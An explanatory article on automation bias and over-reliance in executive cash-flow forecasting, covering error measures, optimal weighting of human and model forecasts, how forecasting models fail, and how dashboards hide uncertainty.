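# Automation bias in managerial financial forecasting: when executives rely too much on AI dashboards and cash-flow models

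## What over-reliance on a financial forecast is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to favour the output of an automated system and to discount information that contradicts it. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits, and later in hospitals. It has become a concern in corporate finance because executives now use software forecasts to plan cash, spending and borrowing. They often read those forecasts on a dashboard, a screen that summarises forecasts and results in figures, charts and alerts. An executive who follows such a forecast too readily may borrow too late or commit money that the company will not have. One who dismisses it too readily loses accuracy that the company has paid for. Distinguishing these two mistakes from each other and from bad luck takes a few definitions and some arithmetic.

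### Who makes the forecasts and what depends on them

A cash-flow forecast is a prediction of the money coming in and going out, and the resulting cash balance, week by week or month by month. In a large company, the treasury department, which manages bank accounts, borrowing and surplus cash, usually compiles it. A separate planning team, often called FP&A (financial planning and analysis), compiles the revenue forecast and the budget. The chief financial officer (CFO) reads all of these. The chief executive, the board and sometimes the company's banks read them in less detail.

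Much of a short-term cash forecast comes from outside the treasury department, according to Boyce's guidance for the Association of Corporate Treasurers, a British professional body. Banks supply opening balances and the items due to clear that day. Operating units predict their own receipts and payments, the treasury system supplies the deals about to settle, and central finance reports one-off items such as a tax payment or an acquisition. Many contributors treat this work as a low priority. Boyce considers a material omission or error the major risk, and the treasurer generally has to judge from experience whether the figures look right.

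Once a treasurer has the forecast figures, the decisions to invest or borrow are almost mechanical. In Boyce's worked example, a company starts the day with 200, receives 2,000 and pays out 1,740, which leaves 460. Company policy is to keep at least 100 in the bank, so the treasurer can invest 360. The forecast for the second day ends at 240 below zero, so the company needs to borrow 340 to keep the same reserve. If the lender requires five days' notice before the company draws on its credit line, the forecast has to extend more than five days ahead. An error found on day four is then expensive to fix.

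Forecasts for later quarters rest on broader assumptions and inform larger decisions, such as hiring, investment and how much debt to raise. Treasurers also take part in some of these decisions. In *AI in corporate treasury*, Miarka (2026) reports April 2025 research by his firm, Crisil Coalition Greenwich. Nearly two-thirds of the treasurers almost always joined senior executives' discussions of risk and hedging, and nearly as many took part in funding decisions.

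The Association for Financial Professionals, an American body, surveyed 332 finance practitioners in August and September 2025 and found that budgets took an average of 8.7 weeks to produce, the same as three years earlier (AFP, 2026). Only 43% of the organisations used a rolling forecast, which staff extend as each period ends. Most relied on a current-year forecast, which covers less and less of the future as the year goes on.

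### How common AI forecasting has become

In a survey of more than 500 treasurers by AFP (2025), over 60% named cash or liquidity forecasting as their most challenging task. Better cash forecasts were also the top priority in a 2026 survey by NeuGroup, a network for corporate treasurers, with 70% of respondents wanting them. Using AI ranked second.

The main figures on AI adoption in finance come from the consulting firm Protiviti's *Synchronize* (2026), which surveyed 902 people worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, 21% of them CFOs. Of those surveyed, 77% said that their finance group used AI. Among those groups, 76% used it for financial forecasting, up from 58% a year earlier, and 40% used it for cash-flow management, up from 33%. Multiplying these shares gives about 59% of all the finance groups using AI for forecasting and about 31% for cash-flow management, compared with roughly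 42% and 24% in 2025.

A second consulting firm, KPMG, got a similar result from a different sample. It surveyed 1,013 senior leaders in 20 countries in March 2026 for *AI in Finance 2026* (2026), and 76% of their organisations were using AI in financial planning. Technology and financial services firms made up 58% of the sample, and KPMG warns that they push up the headline figures.

Treasury departments look less advanced. Crisil Coalition Greenwich surveyed 119 large companies in July 2025. Half had committed resources to AI in treasury, but Miarka reports that fewer than one in ten used it in daily workflows such as forecasting. A February 2026 survey of 142 companies suggests quick progress since then. *Tech in corporate treasury* (Miarka, 2026) reports that nearly half had improved their cash-flow forecasting with AI or planned to, while about one in five large companies still used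 spreadsheets and manual processes. Different wording probably explains part of the gap between these numbers and Protiviti's. "Employing AI" for forecasting can mean anything from running a machine-learning model that feeds the treasury system every night to asking a chatbot for a second opinion.

These surveys are much less clear about whether the forecasts are accurate. In KPMG's sample, 64% reported moderate or significant improvement in forecast accuracy over the past year, but this was their own judgement, with no error figures to support it. Only 29% formally tracked where AI adoption fails. In Protiviti's sample, 35% rated themselves at least moderately effective at measuring the return on their AI spending. Many executives are therefore probably reading AI forecasts without a reliable figure for their usual error, which they need to decide how much weight to give a forecast.

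### Automation bias, over-reliance and algorithm aversion

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". *Trusting the Tool* (2026) recounts that false alarms often cause disuse. In one cockpit experiment on misuse, every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would not respond to such an alert that way. Medical researchers applied the idea to software that advises doctors and found that wrong advice led doctors to make errors they would otherwise have avoided. *Trusting the Tool* extends the idea to ask whether a language model over-relies on the software tools it uses.

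Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on automated advice that is wrong. For example, a customer's payment may have reached the bank but not yet the accounts, so the system counts it a second time as money still to come. A treasurer who then locks the apparent surplus into a three-month deposit makes this error. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. If nobody entered next week's tax payment, the dashboard shows no warning, and the treasurer may fail to notify the bank that the company needs to draw on its credit line. Warning people to check the system's recommendations carefully does little to prevent errors of omission, because in these cases the system has made no recommendation.

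Automation bias is clearest when the person reading a forecast has evidence against it. For example, a financial controller has an email from a customer asking for another month to pay, but she leaves the model's figure for that customer unchanged.

Over-reliance means giving a forecast more weight than its known accuracy and the other available information justify. Automation bias is one cause. Others include a shortage of time and managers' knowledge that they won't be fired for using the official number. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which means giving an algorithm's forecast too little weight, often after seeing it make a mistake. For example, a CFO might see that a model's March forecast was off by 10% and go back to a spreadsheet that is usually off by 15%. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore published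 evidence of the reverse, "algorithm appreciation", and researchers have disagreed since about which is more common.

Research on AI advice often uses a simpler test. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. In the usual definition, people over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. The review found that the measures were still fragmented, with three different views of what appropriate reliance is, and that 20 of the 22 studies had tested novices. The definition also suits questions with a right answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, better than it suits finance. A forecast of next month's cash is almost always wrong by some amount, so anyone who gave it any weight would count as over-relying nearly every month. Finance therefore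 needs measures of the degree of over-reliance.

### Measuring the error and the shift

Suppose an executive expects month-end cash of 4.0 million and the model forecasts 5.0 million. She settles on 4.8 million, and the month closes at 4.1 million.

The commonest measure of how far forecasts miss is MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error. For each period, take the gap between forecast and actual value, ignore its sign, divide it by the actual value, and then average the results:

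MAPE = (1/n) × Σ ( |forecast − actual| / |actual| ) × 100%

Here n is the number of forecasts. For this one month, the model's error is 0.9 / 4.1, or 22%. The executive's final figure misses by 17%, and her first figure would have missed by 2%. MAPE lets a company compare a small subsidiary with a large one, but a modest miss becomes a very large percentage when the actual cash balance is close to zero. For example, a forecast of 0.5 million against an actual balance of 0.05 million has an error of 900%. Treasurers who deliberately keep their accounts near zero are better off measuring errors in currency units.

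The shift rate measures what the reader did with the forecast:

shift rate = (final forecast − first forecast) / (algorithm's forecast − first forecast)

Her rate is (4.8 − 4.0) / (5.0 − 4.0) = 0.8. Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024) used this rate in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it* to study students who forecast share prices with an algorithm's help. A rate of 0 means the person kept their first forecast, 1 means they fully adopted the algorithm's, and anything above 0.5 means the final forecast is closer to the algorithm's than to their first.

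The ratio can fall outside the range of 0 to 1. If she had finished at 5.3 million, her shift rate would have been 1.3. It can also become very large when the two forecasts are close. If the model had said 4.05 million and she had moved to 4.2 million for reasons of her own, the formula would give 4. For such reasons, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), which uses the same ratio under the name "weight of advice", leaves out cases with a small gap and limits the remaining values to between 0 and 1. Averages can also hide differences between managers. A mean of 0.5 may come from managers who all split the difference, or from a group in which half copy the model and half ignore it.

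A simpler practical obstacle for companies is that the formula requires a first forecast, which an executive who opens the dashboard before forming a view does not have.

### How much weight the algorithm deserves

A shift rate of 0.8 could be far too high or a little low, depending on how accurate each forecaster usually is and whether the two tend to err together. Bates and Granger worked out the answer in 1969 for any pair of unbiased forecasts, meaning forecasts that run neither high nor low on average. *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that they chose the weights that minimize the variance of the combined error.

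Call the typical error of the human h and that of the algorithm a, both measured as standard deviations in money, and call the correlation between their errors r. With weight w on the algorithm and 1 − w on the human, the combined error has this variance:

w²a² + (1 − w)²h² + 2w(1 − w)·r·h·a

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = (h² − r·h·a) / (h² + a² − 2·r·h·a)

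Suppose the executive's typical error is 0.6 million, the model's is 0.3 million, and the errors are unrelated, so that r is 0. Then w = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.09) = 0.8. The best final forecast is 0.8 × 5.0 + 0.2 × 4.0 = 4.8 million, exactly where she ended up. Its typical error is about 0.27 million, a little better than the model alone and less than half her own. Other values give other weights:

| Human's typical error (h) | Algorithm's typical error (a) | Correlation (r) | Best weight on the algorithm |
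| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 |

An executive who builds her forecast from the same invoices and sales pipeline that feed the model will tend to err when it errs. In the third row, where the correlation between their errors is 0.5, her own figure adds nothing, and she should use the model's. A person's forecast is worth including when it draws on information that the model lacks, even if the person is clearly less accurate.

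Small departures from the best weight add little error. In the first row, any weight between 0.6 and 1.0 keeps the typical error at 0.30 million or below, so fully adopting the model's forecast there would be over-reliance only in a technical sense. Ignoring the model would double the error.

Companies seldom have the numbers needed for the formula. Both typical errors have to be estimated from past forecasts, and a year of monthly results gives a standard deviation only to within about a fifth either way. Perhaps for this reason, simple averages do well in practice. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes one study's conclusion that there is only a very modest case for anything other than equal weights. An executive who doesn't know how her record compares with the model's can therefore justify averaging the two forecasts. In this example, that would have given her a typical error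 of 0.34 million, instead of 0.27 million with the formula's weights. If the model has a bias, such as forecasting 0.2 million too high on average, she should subtract it before combining the forecasts.

The formula also penalizes misses in either direction equally, although a cash shortfall can mean a bounced payroll and a surplus costs only a little interest. *Forecast combinations* cites a 2004 paper in which Elliott and Timmermann showed that the best weights depend strongly on this kind of asymmetry. Treasurers usually handle it by setting a minimum balance in addition to the forecast, like the reserve of 100 in Boyce's example. An executive who expects 4.8 million but plans her spending as if she had 4.4 million may therefore be trusting the model the right amount.

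### A bad outcome and a bad use of advice

The month closed at 4.1 million, close to her first guess. In the review meeting, it will look as though she gave up a good forecast because of the model. But 4.8 million was the best estimate given what she knew, and over many such months the same approach would be more accurate than both her own forecasts and the model's.

Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), distinguish outcome-graded from strategy-graded reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepted advice that turned out right or rejected advice that turned out wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person deferred to the AI when it could be expected to do better than the person. They argue for strategy-graded reliance because outcomes aren't known when the decision is made, and grading by outcome can give identical decisions opposite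 grades. In their example, two loan applications have the same details and the same AI recommendation, but one borrower repays and the other defaults.

The expectation has to use everything the person knows about the case, and the executive could go wrong by leaving something out. Suppose a large customer has told her that a payment of 0.8 million will arrive a month late. Her forecast of 4.0 million allows for the delay, but the model's 5.0 million does not because nobody entered the news into its data. Corrected for the late payment, the model's forecast is 4.2 million, and the same weights give 0.8 × 4.2 + 0.2 × 4.0 = 4.16 million. If she still settles on 4.8 million, she is over-relying on the model by 0.64 million, even if an unexpected receipt brings the month-end balance to 4.8 million.

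Outcomes are evidence about the figures behind the weights. A miss of 0.9 million is three times the model's supposed typical error of 0.3 million. If the errors follow a bell curve, a miss at least that large should occur in about one month in 370. The executive need not regret her choice, but she has good reason to ask whether 0.3 million is still the right figure, or whether the business has changed since it was calculated.

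Averages over many months can also mislead. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines over- and under-reliance by comparing how often a person accepts an AI's recommendation with how often a fully rational decision-maker would. It separates this from how well the person chooses when to accept, since two people can accept the same share of recommendations while only one of them picks the cases in which the AI has the advantage. An executive who moves her forecast 0.8 of the way to the model's every month, whatever her customers have told her, has a shift rate that looks ideal, but she will still overstate her cash in the month when the large customer pays late.

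## How a cash-flow model makes a forecast and where it fails

A spreadsheet can do the arithmetic of a cash-flow forecast, but models differ in how they predict receipts and payments. Their worst failures usually come from something that was missing from the data or had never happened before.

### From the ledger to the balance

Companies that use the direct method forecast total cash flow by adding up individual items. Bayer, the German drugs and chemicals group, prepared such a forecast three times a year from about 62,000 items (Glaum, Schmidt and Schnürer, 2018, *Processes and Accuracy of Cash Flow Forecasting*).

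The model takes the opening balance from the bank and the unpaid customer invoices from the accounting ledger, which lists an amount, a due date and a customer for each. Many customers pay late, so the model replaces each due date with a predicted payment date. For example, an invoice for 80,000 issued on 1 March with 30-day terms is due on 31 March. If that customer usually pays 12 days late, the model forecasts the payment for 12 April.

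Some models predict probabilities instead of a date. If the 80,000 has a 70% chance of arriving in one week and a 30% chance of arriving two weeks later, the model enters 56,000 in the first week and 24,000 in the later one. This works well across hundreds of invoices, because early payments offset late ones. In a company with four customers, the forecast balances will be smoother than the actual ones, because the whole 80,000 arrives in one week or the other.

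The model treats supplier invoices in much the same way and adds payments with known dates, such as wages, rent, tax and loan interest. Open invoices run out after a month or two, so for later weeks the model has to predict sales that the company has not yet made. It then calculates each week's balance:

closing balance = opening balance + receipts − payments

Each week's closing balance becomes the next week's opening balance, so the error from a lost sale carries into every later balance. An invoice paid two weeks late makes the forecast wrong for only two weeks.

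In *Financial Management System for SMEs*, Małkus, Bobek and Nalepa (2025) describe a small working system of this kind that they built with Cluee, a startup that makes budgeting software for freelancers. One part predicts whether a customer will pay within seven days of the due date, using the invoice amount, the payment terms and the customer's past delays. The second part forecasts hourly work, fixed-fee projects, regular bills and irregular items separately and adds them up, using the first part's predictions to adjust the timing of receipts.

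A simple rule in such a system can bias the forecast. For irregular items, the software compares the average of the past six months with the amount planned for the coming month and uses the larger figure. Małkus and his co-authors call this conservative, which is true for expenses, but using the larger figure for income makes the forecast more optimistic. A freelancer who plans a big invoice and then loses the job will see the full amount in the forecast.

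### Predicting when customers will pay

*Predicting Account Receivables with Machine Learning* (Appel, Malfatti and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype, built with a multinational bank, that predicted invoice payments with up to 81% accuracy. How good that is depends on the share of invoices paid on time. If 80% are, a rule that predicts "on time" for every invoice is 80% accurate but finds none of the late ones.

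Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the success rates on late and on-time invoices, so that guessing scores 0.50. The system that Małkus and colleagues built scored 0.56 on Cluee's 297 invoices. A model could get that score by catching 60% of the late invoices while wrongly flagging 48% of the on-time ones. Half of Cluee's customers had only one or two invoices, which left the model little data to learn from. The same method scored 0.72 on a public IBM dataset of 2,466 invoices.

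Large companies have far more historical data. In *The applicability of machine learning algorithms in accounts receivables management*, Kureljusic and Metz (2023) used more than a million invoices from one of Germany's 40 largest listed companies. Neural networks predicted payment dates best, but naive rules were competitive with the regression models that researchers often use as a baseline. A vendor's claim to beat regression may therefore not mean much.

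### Statistical methods, machine learning and language models

Many companies forecast total receipts directly, especially for weeks beyond the open invoices. The simplest statistical method is a weighted moving average:

next week's receipts = r₁ × last week's + r₂ × the week before's + …

The weights r₁, r₂ and so on sum to 1. A more elaborate method called ARIMA first removes any trend by working with the changes between periods, then predicts from past values and its own recent errors. Both methods use only the history of the series.

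A neural network can also take in other information, such as holidays, and can fit relationships that are not straight lines. Training adjusts its internal weights until its errors on past data are small. In *Cash flow prediction*, Weytjens, Lohmann and Kleinsteuber (2021) compared ARIMA, Prophet (a forecasting tool from Facebook) and two kinds of neural network on receipts from customers. The neural networks were the most accurate, and ARIMA was the least. They designed the comparison for companies with many customers and transactions, such as airlines and retailers, where a network has plenty of examples.

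Since then, developers have released forecasting models that are already trained on huge collections of other series and need no training on the company's own data. Google released one of these, TimesFM-3, in August 2026. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compared it with ARIMA and other classical methods on 7,200 simulated series, forecasting 12 steps ahead. Neither approach was better overall. For each type and length of series, TimesFM-3's average error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method, while automatic ARIMA's was as high as 2.22 times.

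For seasonal series, the results depended strongly on the length of the history. With two years of monthly data, automatic ARIMA almost never fitted a seasonal pattern, and on one type of series TimesFM-3's error was 42% lower than ARIMA's. With four or more years, ARIMA's error on that type was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's. A finance team with only two years of records should therefore check whether its software has found the December peak. On another type of seasonal series, repeating the figure from the same month a year earlier was as accurate as TimesFM-3. Google licenses TimesFM-3's weights only for non-commercial use, so companies also face a legal obstacle to using it.

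More elaborate models do not reliably forecast real financial data better either. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compared several pre-trained models with a standard econometric model at predicting how much the prices of 50 shares, currencies and futures would fluctuate. Only the smallest pre-trained model, with fewer than a million parameters, beat the econometric model at every horizon, by 1.1% to 1.6% on average. On 101 macroeconomic series from after the models' documented training data, Ebrahim and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between TimesFM-3 and the classical methods.

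By contrast, when a user pastes twelve months of receipts into a general language model such as ChatGPT and asks for the thirteenth, the model may generate a number as text without fitting any statistical model to the data. An agent, which is a language model that can operate other software, could run ARIMA instead and report the result. *AccountAgent* (2026) describes an AI accounting assistant that splits a cash-flow series into trend, seasonality and a remainder, forecasts each separately and predicts funding gaps for the next thirty days. The assistant issues a warning when a "health score" falls below 70. The accuracy of such an assistant depends on the method and data behind each answer, which can be hard to identify from the answer alone.

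### Accuracy on real corporate cash flows

Few companies let researchers see their forecasts. When Blanc and Setzer wrote *Analytical debiasing of corporate cash flow forecasts* (2015), they knew of no earlier empirical work on correcting biases in the financial forecasts of large enterprises. They obtained several years of forecasts from 34 subsidiaries of a multinational and found correctable biases in every division.

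People had made these forecasts, and the statistical model's job was to correct them. The method fits a line to each forecaster's record:

actual = a + b × forecast

If a subsidiary's receipts have regularly come in 10% below its forecasts, then a is about 0 and b about 0.9, and the model cuts a new forecast of 5.0 million to 4.5 million. Blanc and Setzer (2015) tested this in a companion paper, *Improving Forecast Accuracy by Guided Manual Overwrite in Forecast Debiasing*, on 10,656 monthly cash-flow volumes, using 2012 and 2013 as the test period. The version that gave recent months more weight reduced the percentage error by a median of 8.0%. This is a relative reduction, so an error of 20% would fall to 18.4%. The version that weighted all months equally did not help. On supplier invoices in the industrial materials division, it increased the error by 12.9%, while the version with more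 weight on recent months reduced it by 10.3%. The forecasters' biases had probably changed over time, so the older months made the correction less accurate.

Automatic correction also damaged some good forecasts. Among the forecasts furthest from the corrected figure, more than a quarter had errors below 20%, which was the median error in the most accurate group. A local manager may have known about a one-off payment that did not show up in past errors.

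At Bayer, Glaum and colleagues found that forecasts of customer invoices were more accurate than forecasts of supplier invoices, even though a company chooses when to pay its suppliers. Supplier forecasts were better where managers checked the inputs closely and did their own calculations instead of accepting figures from other departments at face value.

### When a customer stops paying

A company has 2.0 million in the bank, and its loan agreement requires it to keep at least 1.5 million. Each week it expects to receive 1.0 million and pay out 0.95 million. A customer that accounts for 20% of receipts then stops paying for four weeks. All figures in the table are in millions.

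| Week | Forecast receipts | Actual receipts | Payments | Forecast balance | Actual balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 2.05 | 1.85 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 2.10 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 2.15 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 2.20 | 1.40 |

By the end of week 4, the company is 0.1 million below the minimum and in breach of its loan terms, although the forecast showed a margin of 0.7 million. The error in weekly receipts was 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%, in each of the four weeks. If it is 5% in the other 48 weeks of the year, the annual average is:

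(48 × 5% + 4 × 25%) / 52 = 6.5%

A rise in MAPE from 5% to 6.5% would hardly attract attention in an annual review. MAPE measures the size of the weekly errors but not their direction, and the breach happened because four consecutive errors were in the same direction.

A range around the forecast might not have helped. If the weekly errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve, an average error of 5% means a standard deviation of about 0.063 million for one week and about 0.126 million over four. The forecast margin of 0.7 million is more than five times the four-week figure, so the model's estimated chance of a breach would be less than one in ten million. That estimate is correct for the kind of errors in the company's records, but those records include no month in which a large customer stopped paying.

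Forecasters call this a structural break, a change in conditions that is absent from past data. Ebrahim and colleagues placed the breaks in their simulations before the forecast period, because no method can forecast a break that has not yet happened. Methods differ, however, in how fast they adjust afterwards. Suppose the company updates its forecast every week, using the average of the last four weeks' receipts. After the first missed payment, the forecast for the end of week 4 falls from 2.2 million to 1.85 million. A week later it falls to 1.60 million, and it drops below the minimum, to 1.45 million, only at the end of week 3. The company then has one week to arrange a loan or talk to the lender.

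A model that repeated last week's receipts would correctly forecast 1.40 million at the end of week 1. But it would give the same warning if the customer had only paid on Monday instead of the previous Friday. A model that reacts quickly to real changes also reacts to chance differences in when payments arrive. How quickly it should react depends on whether a false alarm or a late warning costs the company more.

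### Facts that never reach the model

An account manager may hear that a customer is in trouble before the customer misses a payment, but this knowledge often stays in people's heads or email. Appel and colleagues noted that the accounts receivable system they worked with kept no record of the decision-making process, which made payments harder to predict.

Managers may also change the timing of cash on purpose, and *Organizational Information improves Forecast Efficiency of Correction Techniques* (Knöll and Simko, 2017) explains why. A manager about to miss an earnings target, and perhaps a bonus, can hold back supplier invoices within their credit terms or issue customer invoices early. A manager who has already met it can delay customer invoices until January to get a head start on the next year.

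Knöll, Setzer and Laubis (2018), in *On Predictability of Revisioning in Corporate Cash Flow Forecasting*, looked for signs of deliberate management of results in forecasts from 99 subsidiaries of a German multinational. They did not know the real targets, so they estimated each one from the subsidiary's ratio of cash inflows to outflows over the previous three years. In the final round, subsidiaries tended to raise forecasts that were below the presumed target and lower those that were above it. This pattern fits deliberate management, but a business returning to its normal level could produce some of it. Knöll and Simko also found that a correction model was more consistent when it included the distance from the target. The standard deviation of its error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.20, compared with 0.28 for a model that used only past forecasts.

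### Broken data feeds

If the link to one bank fails, the model may receive data showing 0.8 million in receipts for a week when customers actually paid 1.0 million. The data would be the same if a large customer had stopped paying, so the model may forecast a shortage that doesn't exist.

Missing payments are more dangerous because they make the forecast look better. If a file of supplier invoices worth 0.2 million a week fails to load for four weeks, the forecast balance will be 0.8 million too high. Małkus and colleagues' system keeps producing forecasts when some categories of data are missing, which suits freelancers with patchy records. In a larger company, the same feature could produce a cash balance that looks healthy only because a file transfer failed.

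The opening balance needs particular care because an error in it carries into every later week. If the model counts a customer payment twice, that error also carries forward.

### Errors that accumulate and ranges that are too narrow

The balance is the difference between receipts and payments, which are both much larger, so small percentage errors in receipts matter. In the example, the company expects a surplus of only 0.05 million a week, and an ordinary 5% error in receipts is enough to eliminate it.

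How quickly these errors build up depends on whether they cancel out. If s is the standard deviation of the weekly error and r is the correlation between the errors of any two weeks, then after n weeks the error in the balance has this standard deviation:

s × √( n × (1 + (n − 1) × r) )

With s at 0.063 million and no correlation between weekly errors, the figure after 13 weeks is 0.23 million. With a correlation of 0.3 it is 0.49 million, and if every week has the same error it is 0.82 million. Correlated errors are common because one weak sales quarter or one overconfident assumption about late payment affects many weeks.

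Prediction intervals also become too narrow when software assumes that errors are unrelated. Under that assumption, it would draw an 80% range of about 0.29 million either side of the 13-week forecast. If the true correlation is 0.3, that range will contain the actual balance only about 45% of the time.

Many models also assume that errors follow a bell curve, in which extreme weeks are very rare. *Empirical analysis of daily cash flow time series* (2016), a study of 54 small and medium-sized Spanish companies, found that earlier research offered little support for the usual statistical assumptions about cash flows and that some of it was contradictory. One earlier study of 36 companies rejected both the bell curve and the assumption that one day's cash flow is independent of the next.

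Averages can make intervals look better than they are. In the simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals contained 80% to 83% of outcomes on average at each length of history, close to the ideal, but the range was 58% to 92% for individual combinations of series type and length. Intervals can also be too wide. After a break in the history, the classical methods' 80% intervals contained at least 97% of outcomes because the break had inflated their estimate of normal variation. A company that planned around such a range would hold more idle cash than it needed.

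### Language models and recent trends

The best evidence on how language models turn past financial figures into forecasts comes from the stock market. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to predict how they would rank by return the following week. They repeated this for 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people had ranked the same stocks.

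GPT-4o's rankings gave the latest week more than ten times the weight of the week before, compared with about three times in the human rankings. The stocks' returns tended to reverse from one week to the next, so stocks that GPT-4o ranked highly did slightly worse on average. It still reported an average confidence of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, and adjusting for that confidence did not make the forecasts more accurate.

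The researchers then gave GPT-4o the same numbers but described them as quarterly changes in company cash flow, and the results were very similar. This suggests that the habit is not specific to the stock market, though it does not measure accuracy on real cash flows, since the numbers were still stock returns. In another test with simulated monthly returns, the weight on the latest month was about the same when the series tended to continue (6.6) as when it tended to reverse (5.9), although a good forecaster would have treated the two very differently.

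Weekly receipts often rise after a low week and fall after a high one, because a payment that misses one Friday tends to arrive by the next. A language model that projects the latest figure forward would wrongly forecast a shortage after a routine delay and a surplus after a week of early payments.

Changing the prompt reduced the bias but did not remove it. Chen and colleagues measured a weight of 9.17 on the latest month when they asked GPT-4o about the direction of the whole market. Asking it to apply a suitable model reduced the weight to 7.61, and adding a summary of research on this bias reduced it to 6.21. OpenAI's o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar answers to the market question. The result is unlikely to be a fluke, because models from three companies agreed. But all four models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since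 released much stronger ones, so the size of the bias in current models could be quite different.

The same researchers gave GPT-4o up to ten years of a stock's monthly returns and asked for a forecast and an 80% interval for one month's return. Across 485 usable answers, the forecasts averaged 2.0%, compared with 1.38% for the past returns in the prompts and 1.12% for the actual returns. The intervals contained 69.3% of the actual returns. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the past returns would have contained 78.0%.

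The problem was milder in an earlier version of the work by Chen and colleagues. On 10,000 forecasts, GPT-4o's intervals contained 76.9% of outcomes, compared with 79.0% for the historical percentiles. The later sample used stocks from only 50 months, and stocks tend to rise and fall together, so a few unusual months may explain part of the difference between the versions. In both versions, GPT-4o's intervals were too narrow and the historical percentiles did better.

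CFOs have done much worse. In a 2013 study cited by Chen and colleagues, the stock market's actual return fell within the CFOs' 80% intervals only 36% of the time. The tasks differed, since the CFOs forecast the whole market and GPT-4o forecast single stocks. Even so, an executive who rejects a language model's range as too narrow may well replace it with a narrower one.

### Why a backtest can flatter a pre-trained model

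Companies usually judge a model by a backtest, which tests it on past periods using only the data available at the time. This is difficult when the model's training data already covers those periods. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, asked GPT-4o-mini to score the tone of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. In one version of the prompt, they added that the score would help predict stock returns. This addition made the scores better predictors for periods before the model's knowledge cutoff in October 2023 but not for later periods, so it would not have helped anyone making a real forecast.

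Forecasting models like TimesFM-3 raise the same difficulty. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 401 datasets used to evaluate such models. Only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data, and an overlap of just 0.1% could shift the measured MAPE by 8 to 29 percentage points. A private company's ledger is unlikely to be in anyone's training data, but the inflation and interest-rate rises of 2022 are well documented there. A language model tested on that year's cash flows could therefore draw on events that the company's treasurer could not have foreseen.

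## What the dashboard shows and what it leaves out

A cash-flow model usually produces much more information than an executive sees. For example, a company with three business units might have a loan agreement that requires it to hold at least 1.5 million in cash. Its model forecasts each unit's balance at the end of week 6. The last column gives the typical error as a standard deviation, and all figures are in millions.

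| Business unit | Forecast balance | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| South | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Export | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| Group | 2.4 | 0.7 |

The group's error is smaller than the sum of the units' errors because some of them cancel out. If the units' errors are unrelated, the group's error is √(0.4² + 0.3² + 0.5²), or 0.71 million. If they also follow a bell curve, an 80% prediction interval, which should contain the actual balance four times out of five, runs from 1.5 to 3.3 million. The chance of ending below the loan minimum is then about one in ten. A simple dashboard shows the executive only "2.4 million" in green.

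### How a forecast becomes a green number

When a designer leaves the range off the screen, the software has often already calculated it. For example, *ARIMA_PLUS* (2025) describes a forecasting tool in Google's BigQuery database that calculates a single forecast and a range, at whatever confidence level the user chooses. Without the range, an executive may treat the gap of 0.9 million between the forecast and the minimum as spare cash and spend it on a machine. Spending it is an error of commission that raises the chance of a breach from one in ten to one in two.

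Adding up the units' cash hides Export's shortage of 0.6 million. That does no harm if the company can move cash from North overnight. If North's cash is in a country that restricts transfers, Export needs a loan, and nobody looking at the group total would know to arrange one.

A weekly total can also hide a shortfall within the week. If wages go out on Thursday and customers pay on Friday, the Friday balance does not show how low cash fell on Thursday. Forecast ranges for single weeks don't show the risk across several weeks. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) explains how to get a range for each period from several kinds of model, which is enough for a decision about one period, such as whether to sound a furnace alarm. But a loan may require a minimum balance every week. If each of six weeks has a 10% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 10% if the same bad outcome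 causes them all, and 47% if the weeks are independent.

Traffic-light colours remove more information. According to Stacey Barr's *Traffic lighting*, a consultant's guide to performance reports, companies almost always base them on the percentage difference between a result and a target, a budget or last month's figure. Our company's light turns green whenever the forecast is above 1.5 million. It would be green both at 3.0 million, where the chance of a breach is about 2%, and at 1.6 million, where the chance is 44%.

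Some dashboards use a language model to write a comment on the figures. Suppose the forecast has risen by 0.8 million in a month because South's file of supplier invoices has not loaded for four weeks. A language model that receives only the totals could write that cash has improved because of lower supplier payments. The comment fits the data, but nobody has checked the cause, and an executive who reads it is less likely to ask why the forecast rose.

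### When the screen shows only alerts

Some screens show nothing unless a figure crosses a threshold. This saves time, but an empty screen can mean that nothing is wrong or that the system has missed a problem. In the example, an alert on the group balance would miss Export's shortage, the missing invoices and the one-in-ten chance of a breach.

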